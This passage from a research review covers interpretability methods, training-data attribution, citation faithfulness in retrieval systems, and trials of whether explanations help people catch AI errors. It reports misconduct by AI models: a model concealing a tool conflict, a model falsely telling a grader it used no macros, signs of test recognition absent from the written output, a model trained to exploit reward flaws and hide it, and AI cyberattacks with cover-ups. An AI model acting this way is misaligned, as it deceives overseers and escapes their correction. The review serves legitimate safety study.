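The number α sets the strength of the intervention. When α was high enough, the model stopped using "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". The intervention worked only about half the time, and some endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activations entirely with the rebuilt ones had no effect in Opus 4.6, but it worked in Claude Haiku 3.5 at a layer where earlier research had located rhyme planning.

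The edit contained the word "mouse", so it may have made that word more likely without changing any plan. In another experiment, Opus 4.6 was asked for a random odd number, but its instructions included a line of code that rewarded even ones. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, though the descriptions did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and applied the difference at a single position. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change of activations. Because this edit named no number, the result is better evidence that the description had captured something the answer depended on. However, the model's original behaviour varied with small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

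### Using descriptions in investigations

Anthropic used the method to examine Opus 4.6 before release. In one test, a user gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and asked it to use a tool that runs code. The testers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict, although its instructions required it to report results accurately.

According to the descriptions, the model worked out 491 before it called the tool, and later used that answer instead of the tool's. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the point where the model wrote the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this to mean that the model registered the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive anyone. The timing makes this interpretation reasonable, but the descriptions alone cannot establish it.

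An attribution graph supported the first part of the account. Features for "ends with 91" were active while the model was still reading the problem. In the graph, both this early answer and the tool's result influenced the output, but the early answer had more influence. The two methods approximate the computation in different ways, so their agreement is good evidence. The finding matters for safety because a user who saw only the correct number would assume it came from the tool. If the tool had been right and the early answer wrong, the model could have reported the wrong number as the tool's result through the same mechanism.

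Other cases led researchers to faulty training data. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one conversation, the model answered in Russian after the user mentioned vodka. The descriptions referred to Russian well before that mention, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They found the same pattern in conversations that switched to Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. This made them suspect that the training data contained questions translated into English with answers left in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched it.

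In another case, the model repeatedly wrote 48 as the answer to a mathematics problem, although its own calculations kept giving 24. The team suspected it had memorised a problem with a wrong answer from the training data, and the descriptions helped them trace the behaviour to that source. Here and in the language cases, the descriptions only had to suggest where to look, as LIME did with the newsgroup messages, because the training data provided the proof.

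Descriptions have also revealed what looks like an attempt to mislead a grader. During training, a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, had to complete a task without macros, which are small automated routines. It used one anyway and added a line stating that it had used none. The descriptions mentioned a presumed grader and presented the line as a trick, but the model's written output did neither. Researchers did not repeat this case with an edited description, so it is weaker evidence than the experiment with odd and even numbers.

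### False claims in the descriptions

Descriptions often include false details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description included the false claim that the passage mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used another language model to extract such claims and check them against the text. The rate of false claims was substantial and stayed roughly flat throughout training, even as the FVE rose.

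Most of the false claims were related to the subject. Claims about the general theme of a text were more often true than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring words were more often true than those that appeared once. Deleting a true claim from a description damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference varied too much to be used to identify individual errors. The researchers therefore recommend reading for repeated themes and ignoring isolated details.

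These checks are possible only because the input text is available for comparison. There is no such record of what the model represented internally, so the same checks can't be applied to claims about internal states, which are the claims an investigator cares about. Those claims may be more or less reliable than claims about the text. The title of Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), includes the phrase "Turning Claude's thoughts into text", which claims more than these measurements support.

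One partial solution is to change something that should affect an internal state and see whether the descriptions also change. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this for signs that a model recognised a situation as a test. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test could pass every safety check. They took 50 random positions from each response and counted the response as showing recognition if the description at any of them referred to a test.

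By this measure, signs that the model recognised a test appeared in more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the written text never mentioned a test. The method flagged two of 50 ordinary programming sessions, and both were about designing evaluations. Rewriting the test questions to sound more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged on all 11 evaluations that the researchers tried, although some differences were small enough to be chance. Pushing the activations towards or away from "this is a test" raised or lowered the rate, respectively, as expected.

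The percentages themselves mean little, because counting a response based on one position in 50 is an arbitrary rule. A higher rate on one evaluation than on another is still informative. The method also missed some cases. In a test that gave the model an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, the written text mentioned the possibility of a test more often than the descriptions did, and the descriptions showed no sign of it even at words next to those remarks. The absence of such signs therefore does not show that the model failed to recognise a test.

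### Whose knowledge the descriptions contain

A verbalizer is a language model, so it can add facts from its own training. If the activations indicate that the text was about the United States, it can write "the currency is the dollar" whether or not the target model had represented the dollar. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this affects two earlier methods. Patchscopes inserts the activations from one word into a copy of the model that has had no further training. LIT trains the copy to answer questions about the activations from all the words.

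The researchers asked for facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. For comparison, they gave the same questions to a model that received only the original text and no activations.

| Method | Correct answers, Llama 3.1 8B | Correct answers, Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | 38% | 27% |
| LIT | 64% | 61% |
| Text only, no activations | 64% | 68% |

Patchscopes had less information because it received activations from only one word. LIT received all the activations and still did no better than the model that received none. Success on such questions therefore cannot show that a method reads anything from the target model beyond that model's input.

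Li and colleagues then trained a separate model to recover the original text from the activations, and gave this recovered text to an ordinary Llama model, which answered 64% of the questions correctly, the same as LIT. Reconstructing the text and then answering from its own knowledge would therefore be enough to explain LIT's results, though the experiment does not prove that LIT works this way. In another experiment, the describing models knew facts that the target model did not. They often supplied those facts from their own knowledge, so their answers misrepresented the target.

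Li and colleagues did not test natural language autoencoders, which differ in some relevant ways from the methods they did test. The verbalizer receives no question that might suggest an answer, and its reward depends on rebuilding the activations. The experiments with edited descriptions also go beyond recovering the input, because the edits changed what the target model did. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that the verbalizer could infer things the activations do not contain. They also say that a language model with access to the full input would probably do well on all five tests they used to track training progress.

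Their auditing experiment shows how hard it is to separate the two sources. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned about a fictitious Oxford study of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The study listed 52 supposed flaws, including a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the target to exploit most of them and hide this. Another AI system then had to find the cause of the target's behavior. It could do so with natural language autoencoders even without access to the target's training data, because some of the autoencoders' descriptions referred to known flaws in reward models or named the Oxford study.

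The verbalizer started as a copy of the target, so it had also learned about the study. When given activations about a chocolate recipe, it might have reproduced what it had learned instead of decoding the activations. However, the outputs of verbalizers trained on a later layer did not mention reward models, and earlier research had also found no features for reward-model flaws at such layers. This is evidence against that explanation, because the choice of layer should have mattered less if the verbalizer had relied only on what it had learned.

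The source of the knowledge hardly mattered for this audit, because any knowledge in the copy must also have been in the target. It would matter in an accident investigation, because explaining the output requires evidence that the model used the study when it wrote the recipe, not just that the model contained knowledge of the study. Investigators could edit the description and see whether the recipe changed, but such edits worked only about half the time in the rhyming test.

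When the auditing system could search only the texts from the target's first stage of training, which included the documents about the fictitious study, it often found them almost at once, and natural language autoencoders did not help. When it could also search the data from later training, it mostly searched there instead, and natural language autoencoders made it more likely to find the cause. They are most useful when nobody has the relevant documents or knows where to search. They are also slow. A verbalizer writes about 500 word pieces for each one it describes, so covering every word piece in a conversation of more than about 10,000 is impractical.

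### A change of priorities at Anthropic

On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its original goal of breaking neural networks down into understandable parts and fully explaining how those parts produce behaviour. The team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar move from ambitious reverse engineering to practical problems in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025.

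One of Lindsey's reasons is that it has proved difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely. Another is that written reasoning may become less useful for catching problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its steps, and OpenAI has reported reduced monitorability for Astra. If written reasoning reveals less, developers need tools that examine the activations directly.

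In recent incidents, Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators need to find the cause of a model's decision in such cases and explain it to the public, without waiting for a complete theory of the network.

Turning activations into text has proved easier, and Anthropic now uses tools that do this as the basis for some of its monitors of deployed models. Lindsey does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be the main defence.

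## Experiments on tracing outputs to training data and cited sources

An engineer may want to know where an output came from, as Anthropic's researchers did when they found the malformed training data. That could mean asking which training texts resemble the output, which training texts caused it, or which retrieved document the system used. People often mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another.

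### Texts that match an output

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) describe *OLMoTrace*, a tool that finds parts of a language model's output that appear word for word in its training data. It works for the OLMo models of the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the data it trains them on. The training data for OLMo-2-32B-Instruct contains 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion word pieces.

The tool is fast because its developers sort every position in the training data in advance, in alphabetical order of the text that follows it. To look up a stretch of output, the tool finds where it would fall in this order. The longest match must begin at one of the two neighbouring entries, so one lookup is enough. The tool repeats this from every position in the output, drops matches that lie inside longer ones, and keeps those that are long and contain rare words. It then fetches up to ten documents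 for each match. Across 98 conversations, with responses averaging 458 word pieces, the process took 4.46 seconds on average.

When OLMo wrote that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", the tool showed web pages containing the same words. A reader can open these pages and judge whether they are reliable. But the model may have learned the date from other pages that worded it differently, and deleting every matching page might not change the output. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat a match as a cause of the output or as evidence for it.

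Exact matching also misses sources that differ in small ways. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on program code with renamed variables. Each new name interrupts the match, leaving short fragments that many files share. OLMoTrace did well on excerpts of seven word pieces, but on excerpts longer than 15 pieces it ranked the true source far lower than a rival method.

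Matches may also lie outside the part of the output that matters. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) traced a model's moral judgements and found 86% of the matching word pieces in the model's reasoning and only about 1% in its decision. The decision is much shorter than the reasoning, which probably explains part of the gap.

### Influence functions

To find causes, researchers ask how the output would have changed if one training example had counted slightly more. Let cᵢ be how much example i counts during training, where 1 is normal and 0 means leaving it out. If f is some measurement of the trained model's output, the influence of example i is

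∂f/∂cᵢ, with every c equal to 1

Suppose a simple program recommends the average of three past doses, 60, 70 and 110 milligrams, which is 80. The influence of the last dose is 10, so counting that dose 1% more would raise the recommendation by about 0.1 milligrams. By this estimate, leaving the dose out would lower the recommendation by 10, to 70, but the average of the other two is actually 65. The error arises because the estimate is linear, while the real effect is not. The estimate becomes more accurate when each example is a small part of the data.

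For a neural network, f depends on the whole training run. The usual shortcut works from the finished network:

influence of z on z′ ≈ ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is a training example, z′ is the output under investigation, and L is the loss, which is low when the model assigns a text a high probability. The gradient ∇L(z) describes how training on z would shift the network's weights, and ∇L(z′) does the same for the output. H describes how the average loss curves as the weights change. A high score means that without z in its training data, the model would have assigned z′ a lower probability.

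H has a row and a column for every weight, so for a model with a billion weights it would have 10¹⁸ entries. Researchers therefore approximate it, and *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of doing so. GradSim leaves H out and only measures how similar the two gradients are. TrackStar estimates H from correlations among gradients, and K-FAC builds it from smaller tables for each layer. The formula also assumes that training ended at a minimum of the loss, which is rarely true of neural networks, and the standard fixes change what the score measures.

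*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) used a variant of K-FAC to calculate influence scores for models with up to 52 billion weights. It compared the scores with a mathematical substitute for retraining, so whether they agree with real retraining at that scale remained an open question.

### Checks against retraining

The linear datamodeling score is the standard way to check an attribution method against real retraining. Researchers remove a random part of the training data, often 1%, retrain the model and record its loss on a test example. They repeat this for many random removals. The attribution method predicts each loss by adding up its influence estimates for the removed examples, and the score is the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses. A perfect ranking scores 1, and guessing scores about 0.

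In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) calculate influence without approximating it, by working backwards from the output through every training step and adding up each example's contribution. With 1% of the data removed, their method scored 0.96 for a small image classifier, compared with about 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model they fine-tuned on instructions, it scored 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than guessing.

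*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 0.995 for the same method on a language model with 92 million weights, checked against 300 retrained models. Scores depend on how much data the testers remove. On the image classifier, the method scored 0.91 with 1% of the images removed and 0.78 with 5% removed. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) reports tests with half of the data removed, so its results are not comparable with these.

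The method holds the order of the data and all other random choices fixed. It therefore predicts how one particular model would have turned out with different data, which is what an accident investigator needs. However, each output requires its own pass through training, which takes three to five times as much computation as the training itself. Chen and colleagues reduced the number of passes by measuring combinations of outputs together. With 100 passes for 500 outputs, their score on the language model fell to 0.55.

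For language models, these near-perfect scores cover only fine-tuning. Both experiments started from an existing model and traced a small final round of training, which used 2,048 pieces of text in Chen and colleagues' experiment. Neither experiment would trace a fault that the model had picked up earlier.

Random removals also give little information about repeated mistakes. If forty documents give the same wrong dose, removing one may change nothing, so each could get a low score even though together they caused the fault. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) finds that such redundancy makes attribution worse. Testing single examples directly takes a lot of computation, because the randomness of training easily hides a small effect. *LoRIF* (2026) trained 2,550 models to measure the effects of 50 examples on a small GPT-2 model.

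### Tracing facts to early training

Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence scores on the main stage of training. They trained small GPT-2-type models from scratch, then trained others without the sentences that could have taught a particular fact. For "Warsaw is the capital of Poland", they removed every sentence they could find that named both Warsaw and Poland. They also removed sentences that named only one of the two, unless that name was very common.

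Removing the sentences lowered accuracy on facts that Wikipedia supported only from 20.5% to 17.3%. The filter may have missed some wordings, and the models could infer some answers from related facts. The researchers tested the scores on the facts that the full Wikipedia model got right and the model trained without those sentences got wrong, of which there were only 261.

At best, 26% of the ten highest-ranked sentences for a fact named both places, or 35% on another collection of texts. That is far better than picking at random from five million sentences, but most of the sentences an engineer would find in the top ten still didn't name both places. With K-FAC, 66% of the top sentences on Wikipedia contained only one of the two names, such as the fragment "Buenos Aires, October 23." Some of these may have contributed to the model's answer, since frequent mentions of a city can make it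 a likelier answer, but the experiment cannot separate their effect from that of sentences stating the fact.

In the grammar tests, up to 86% of the top results for sentences such as "There are few cars" contained the construction under study. For reflexive pronouns, as in "The boy hurt himself", the best influence method reached 30%, while a plain word search reached 100%. These results all come from small models, with one training run per condition.

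### Correct and faithful citations

Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation, in which they search a collection of documents, put the best passages into the language model's prompt and have the model cite them. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document also influenced the statement.

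Suppose a hospital's assistant cites the current dosing guide for a dose of 70 milligrams. The guide lists 70, so nobody notices that the number came from the model's training instead. When the hospital changes the guide to 60, the assistant may still answer 70 and cite the new edition.

AI models often cite sources that do not fully support their claims. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) checked 4,649 citations that three models made to real biomedical sources. The cited source fully supported the claim in 37.4% of cases, partly in 46.7% and not at all in 15.9%. The last figure was 10.6% with a different AI judge. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark on which commercial research tools had citation accuracies between 78% and 94%.

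The measured rate of unsupported citations depends on the checker. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) reports that a checker that reads only the start of each passage inflates this rate severalfold. A threshold set to catch 90% of easy artificial errors caught only 37% of harder, human-labelled errors.

### Changing the documents

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested whether a model's answer relied on the retrieved passages. They took a value, usually a date, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked the question again. A model that gave the false value had used the passages, while one that repeated the original had answered from memory.

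| Model | Claims from memory | Share of these with a citation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% | 94% |

The four larger models cited passages about as often for remembered claims as for claims they had taken from the passages. The smallest model's 17% is one claim out of six.

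These figures come from dates moved by 18 to 40 years, and the rate varied with the size of the shift. For Qwen2.5-7B, it fell to 4.6% with shifts of two to five years and rose to 16.3% with shifts of 120 to 200 years. The models seem to rely on memory more often when a passage looks wrong. The rates apply to conflicts between memory and documents, and may not hold when the two agree. Qwen2.5-14B gave a more useful answer in about a quarter of its records, reporting both the false date and the one it remembered and objecting that the source seemed wrong.

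Abbas and colleagues also ran a standard checker that judges whether a passage supports a claim. It separated remembered claims from the others no better than chance, which they attribute to models choosing citations that agree with their answers. Such a check must fail for that reason in ordinary use, where the cited source does support the remembered claim, but this doesn't explain the failure here, because the edited passages contradicted the remembered dates and the checker should have detected the contradiction.

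Comparing the model's predictions with and without the passages worked better. On average, this method ranked a remembered claim above one from the passages in 79% of pairs. But it mainly detects what a model has memorized. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original value without any passages for 220 claims, but followed the edited passage for 191 of them. On every model, most of the claims the method flagged were false alarms.

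### Moving a citation with a few words

Wallat and colleagues tested the citations of Command R+, a model built for retrieval. They copied short phrases from its answers into other documents and ran the model again. It cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the document was chosen at random, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else.

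Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added a comparison without the planted words, which matters most for documents the model had already cited. In their version, the model cited such a document somewhere in its answer 79% to 90% of the time with the planted words. Without the planted words, the rate was 100%, because Khan and Bhuyan had selected documents the model already cited. A raw rate like the 55% can therefore overstate the effect.

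Qwen2.5-7B moved its citation to the altered passage for 9% to 15% of claims on three question sets based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set based on other web texts. The comparison rate for relevant but uncited passages was zero, so the effect was real. In one case, the model correctly cited an article on Heath Ledger for his role as the Joker, but cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon after the researchers added four words of its answer to that summary. Three search agents trained with rewards for correct answers did no better than the model they started from.

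Khan and Bhuyan concede that the altered passage contains the words, so citing it might count as following instructions. The test shows that a passage's wording can lead a model to cite it, but it doesn't show where the answer came from.

Evidence from inside a model suggests that answering and citing are partly separate. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B the same question once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, then copied activations from one run into the other. Citing depended heavily on whether the same name appeared in both the document and the question. Amplifying the parts of the network responsible for citing by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations and hardly affected the answers. These were short questions about single facts, and the same change helped much less when an answer required several documents.

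Another approach removes one document at a time and measures how the output changes. In an example from *ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026), a model answered whether two film directors had the same nationality. One cited document had only a weak influence, while seven uncited ones counted as influential. The number seven means little, because the method measures changes in wording as well as in the answer and sets its threshold so that about half the documents will usually pass. Still, the example is a reason to test uncited documents as well as cited ones.

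### Looking for the origin of a fault

Suppose the hospital's assistant recommends a single dose of 140 milligrams and cites the guide, but the guide gives 140 milligrams as the daily total, split into two doses. An engineer can change the guide's figure to 160 and repeat the question. If the answer changes to 160, the model used the guide and misread it. If the answer stays at 140, the model probably relied on its training, though it may instead have discounted the edited figure. This test requires the retrieved passages, the same model version and the original settings, but no training data. A hospital that rents a closed model can therefore run it if the hospital controls the documents and the vendor has not replaced the model.

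If the model learned the number in training, a word search could find training documents that recommend 140 milligrams at once. The search requires the complete training data, which companies often keep secret, but not the model's weights. OLMoTrace also needs 40 terabytes of fast storage. The engineer would get a list of suspect pages to read and correct.

Influence scores can also find examples that share no words with the output, and they work for images. For the braking network, they might pick out training photographs in which pedestrians cast shadows. *CUPID* (2025) applies them to the data that robots learn from. Computing the scores requires the training data and the weights, and the most accurate method also requires replaying the training in its exact order. In practice, only the developer can meet all these requirements. The scores are predictions, and to test them the developer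 would have to retrain the network without the suspect photographs, or with more pedestrians in flat light, and see whether it still brakes for shadows.

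## Experiments on whether people can use explanations to catch errors

An engineer looking for the source of a wrong dose can edit documents and rerun the model, but a doctor or pharmacist usually has to decide whether to follow the answer from only the answer itself and its explanation. To test whether explanations help people notice errors, researchers give participants advice that is sometimes wrong and count how often they follow it.

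### Clinicians with a biased AI

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues showed 457 US hospital clinicians short case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. For each patient, the clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause. Their baseline accuracy, measured on two cases without AI, was 73.0%. Of the next six cases, three came with predictions from a standard AI model and three with predictions from a systematically biased one. About half the clinicians also saw an image explanation of each prediction.

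| AI model | Change from baseline without explanations | Change with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, explanations recovered only about two points of the lost accuracy. The 95% confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the true effect could be zero or a moderate benefit.

According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations did show that the model was relying on irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Jabbour told the medical news outlet The Hospitalist that the team was surprised clinicians missed such obvious signs. The trial was a web survey, however, and clinicians might look more carefully at a real patient's X-ray.

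### A transparent model with a visible mistake

Heat maps are hard to interpret, but people also missed errors when they could read the whole model. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments in which 3,800 members of the public estimated New York apartment prices with help from a simple formula. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some participants also saw the formula's weights.

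The last apartment in the first experiment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its prediction was much too high. Participants who could see this weight stayed closer to the bad prediction than those who could not. The result was the same when the researchers repeated the experiment with 750 new people and lower prices. Yet participants who saw a two-input version of the formula were the best at predicting its output, so they understood how it worked.

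Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra detail distracted people from the odd apartment. In the fourth experiment, some participants saw a note pointing out unusual apartments, and the harm from transparency almost disappeared. People who saw the formula also corrected its mistakes better in the third experiment, where everyone made their own estimate before seeing the prediction.

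### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice. Suppose an AI is right with probability p, and a person only has to accept or reject its answer. If the person accepts a share o of the wrong answers and rejects a share u of the right ones, then

accuracy of the person's decisions = p(1 − u) + (1 − p)(1 − o)

If the AI is right 90% of the time, a person who rejects 30% of its right answers and accepts 50% of its wrong ones decides correctly in 68% of cases. If explanations make this person more trusting, so that they reject only 20% of the right answers but accept 60% of the wrong ones, accuracy rises to 76% even though they catch fewer errors. When a missed error can kill a patient and an unnecessary rejection only leads to a second look, the explanations may have made the system more dangerous. Trials should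 therefore report both how often people reject right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. When people must also supply their own answer, they can reject a wrong one and still get the answer wrong.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports results close to this pattern. Written explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The paper warns against taking the result as evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

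Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found a clearer increase in over-reliance. They gave 308 people difficult factual questions, along with answers from a fictitious language model. Adding an explanation made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared several types of explanation. Five groups of 25 high school graduates judged a language model's answers to problems from a demanding Indian engineering entrance exam. Half of the answers were wrong. The participants knew enough science to follow an explanation but usually could not solve the problem themselves.

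| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning texts make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. Their figures do not support this for the full reasoning text, which raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. They recommend giving arguments for and against each answer, since that format had the lowest over-reliance. The idea is promising, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a seven-point difference between groups could easily be due to chance.

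### Trials with professionals

Professionals also over-rely on AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) reports a similar effect of experience in dermatology experiments by Xu and colleagues. Explanations from language models increased lay people's bias towards the AI's answer, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice.

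Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, report a large benefit from written explanations. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 published cases with scans. One group worked without AI. The others received either GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who received only the diagnosis.

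Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing GPT-4's reasoning helped radiologists find and correct its errors. However, radiologists followed 30.4% of wrong diagnoses when they saw the reasoning, about the same share as when they saw only the diagnosis (25.0% to 30.6%). Part of the improvement in radiologists' diagnoses may have come from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and 75% when it did not. Among cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant effect. That comparison leaves out many cases where advice could make a difference, and a separate analysis adjusting for GPT-4's errors still favoured the reasoning. The trial is therefore good evidence that showing the reasoning improved diagnoses, but weak evidence that it helped radiologists catch errors.

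The ranked list did worse, with radiologists following its first suggestion in 63.3% to 80.0% of the cases where that suggestion was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five options may seem complete, so doctors stop looking for other diagnoses.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians made 736 paired decisions on dermatology questions. Their invitations did not mention that some of the model's answers and citations were wrong. As the title indicates, the physicians became more accurate overall but also relied on false advice.

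Results for heat maps are mixed. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans, one of only eight studies the review rated as having a low risk of bias. AI predictions raised the neurosurgeons' accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding heat maps raised it to 88.5%, but the further gain was not significant. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* similarly found that predictions reduced clinicians' errors, while adding explanations did not significantly change how much they relied on the model. However, *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* cites a study by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists looking for lung lesions were 4.7 points more accurate with heat maps than with AI predictions alone.

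In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) asked eight professionals to mark brief disturbances in sleep recordings, about twelve hours of data each. A transparent version of the AI showed feature attributions, its confidence and its decision threshold. When the professionals used the AI to check work they had already done, the transparent version improved their median performance by about 30% over a black-box version, but it also took them longer. One of the study's two standards for a correct answer was the clinical scoring used to train the AI, so professionals could do better by that standard just by agreeing with the AI more often.

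### Whether people notice unfaithful explanations

Most of these trials varied whether people saw an explanation, not whether it was faithful. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varied faithfulness. The researchers showed 200 people wavy lines that a simulated AI assigned to one of two classes, depending on whether a certain stretch contained a peak or a valley. Random peaks and valleys elsewhere hid this stretch, so participants needed the explanation, a heat map, to find it. In three of the four groups, the researchers shifted the heat map so it only partly covered the right stretch. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants predicted the AI's decision for 20 new lines.

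| Overlap of heat map and decisive stretch | Decisions predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so participants had learned very little from heat maps with 70% overlap. The drop in accuracy between 100% and 85% overlap could be due to chance. Even with fully correct heat maps, only 14 of 51 participants could name the pattern that decided the class.

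Participants also rated the explanations and their own understanding. These ratings matched their performance only when the heat maps were fully correct. A company would need to know that its explanations were faithful before relying on such ratings, so it could not use them to check faithfulness. The simulated AI never made a mistake, so the trial measured understanding, not error detection.

People sometimes react to unfaithful explanations. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), a trial with 327 participants, found that trust in a system of medium accuracy fell when its explanations matched the model poorly. In *Why Would You Suggest That?* (2024), Sharma and colleagues had a language model lie about its reasoning in some of its explanations. Participants trusted these explanations less when they ranked several responses. But according to Palod and colleagues,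 participants rated them as equally trustworthy when they saw each response alone, as a doctor or pharmacist normally would.

### Why stated trust is a poor substitute

Asking people whether they trust a system is easier than planting errors, but their answers may not match what they do. In the study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, participants said they were more confident in the transparent formula with two inputs than in the black box with eight, but they followed both equally closely. In *Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026), people compared pairs of responses from a system that retrieves documents, and they did not always trust the better response more.

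High ratings of explanations can accompany worse decisions. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024), a study of 136 people, found that trust, satisfaction and perceived helpfulness all correlated negatively with performance. This can happen because a good argument for a wrong answer is both satisfying and misleading. When participants in a study by Palod and colleagues found a reasoning text helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time and judged it correctly 55.8% of the time. When they found the text unhelpful, they accepted the answer 35.6% of the time and judged it correctly 66.7% of the time, partly because most of those answers were wrong.

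An explanation can also lower trust in a system by helping people see its errors. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested citations that connect a chatbot's statements to the steps of its data analysis. People rated incorrect statements as less accurate with these citations than with program code or no explanation. They also rated the chatbot as less reliable with citations than with code, perhaps because its errors were easier to see. A vendor aiming for high trust ratings might have removed the citations, even though they were more useful for catching errors.

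### Answers that are cheap to check

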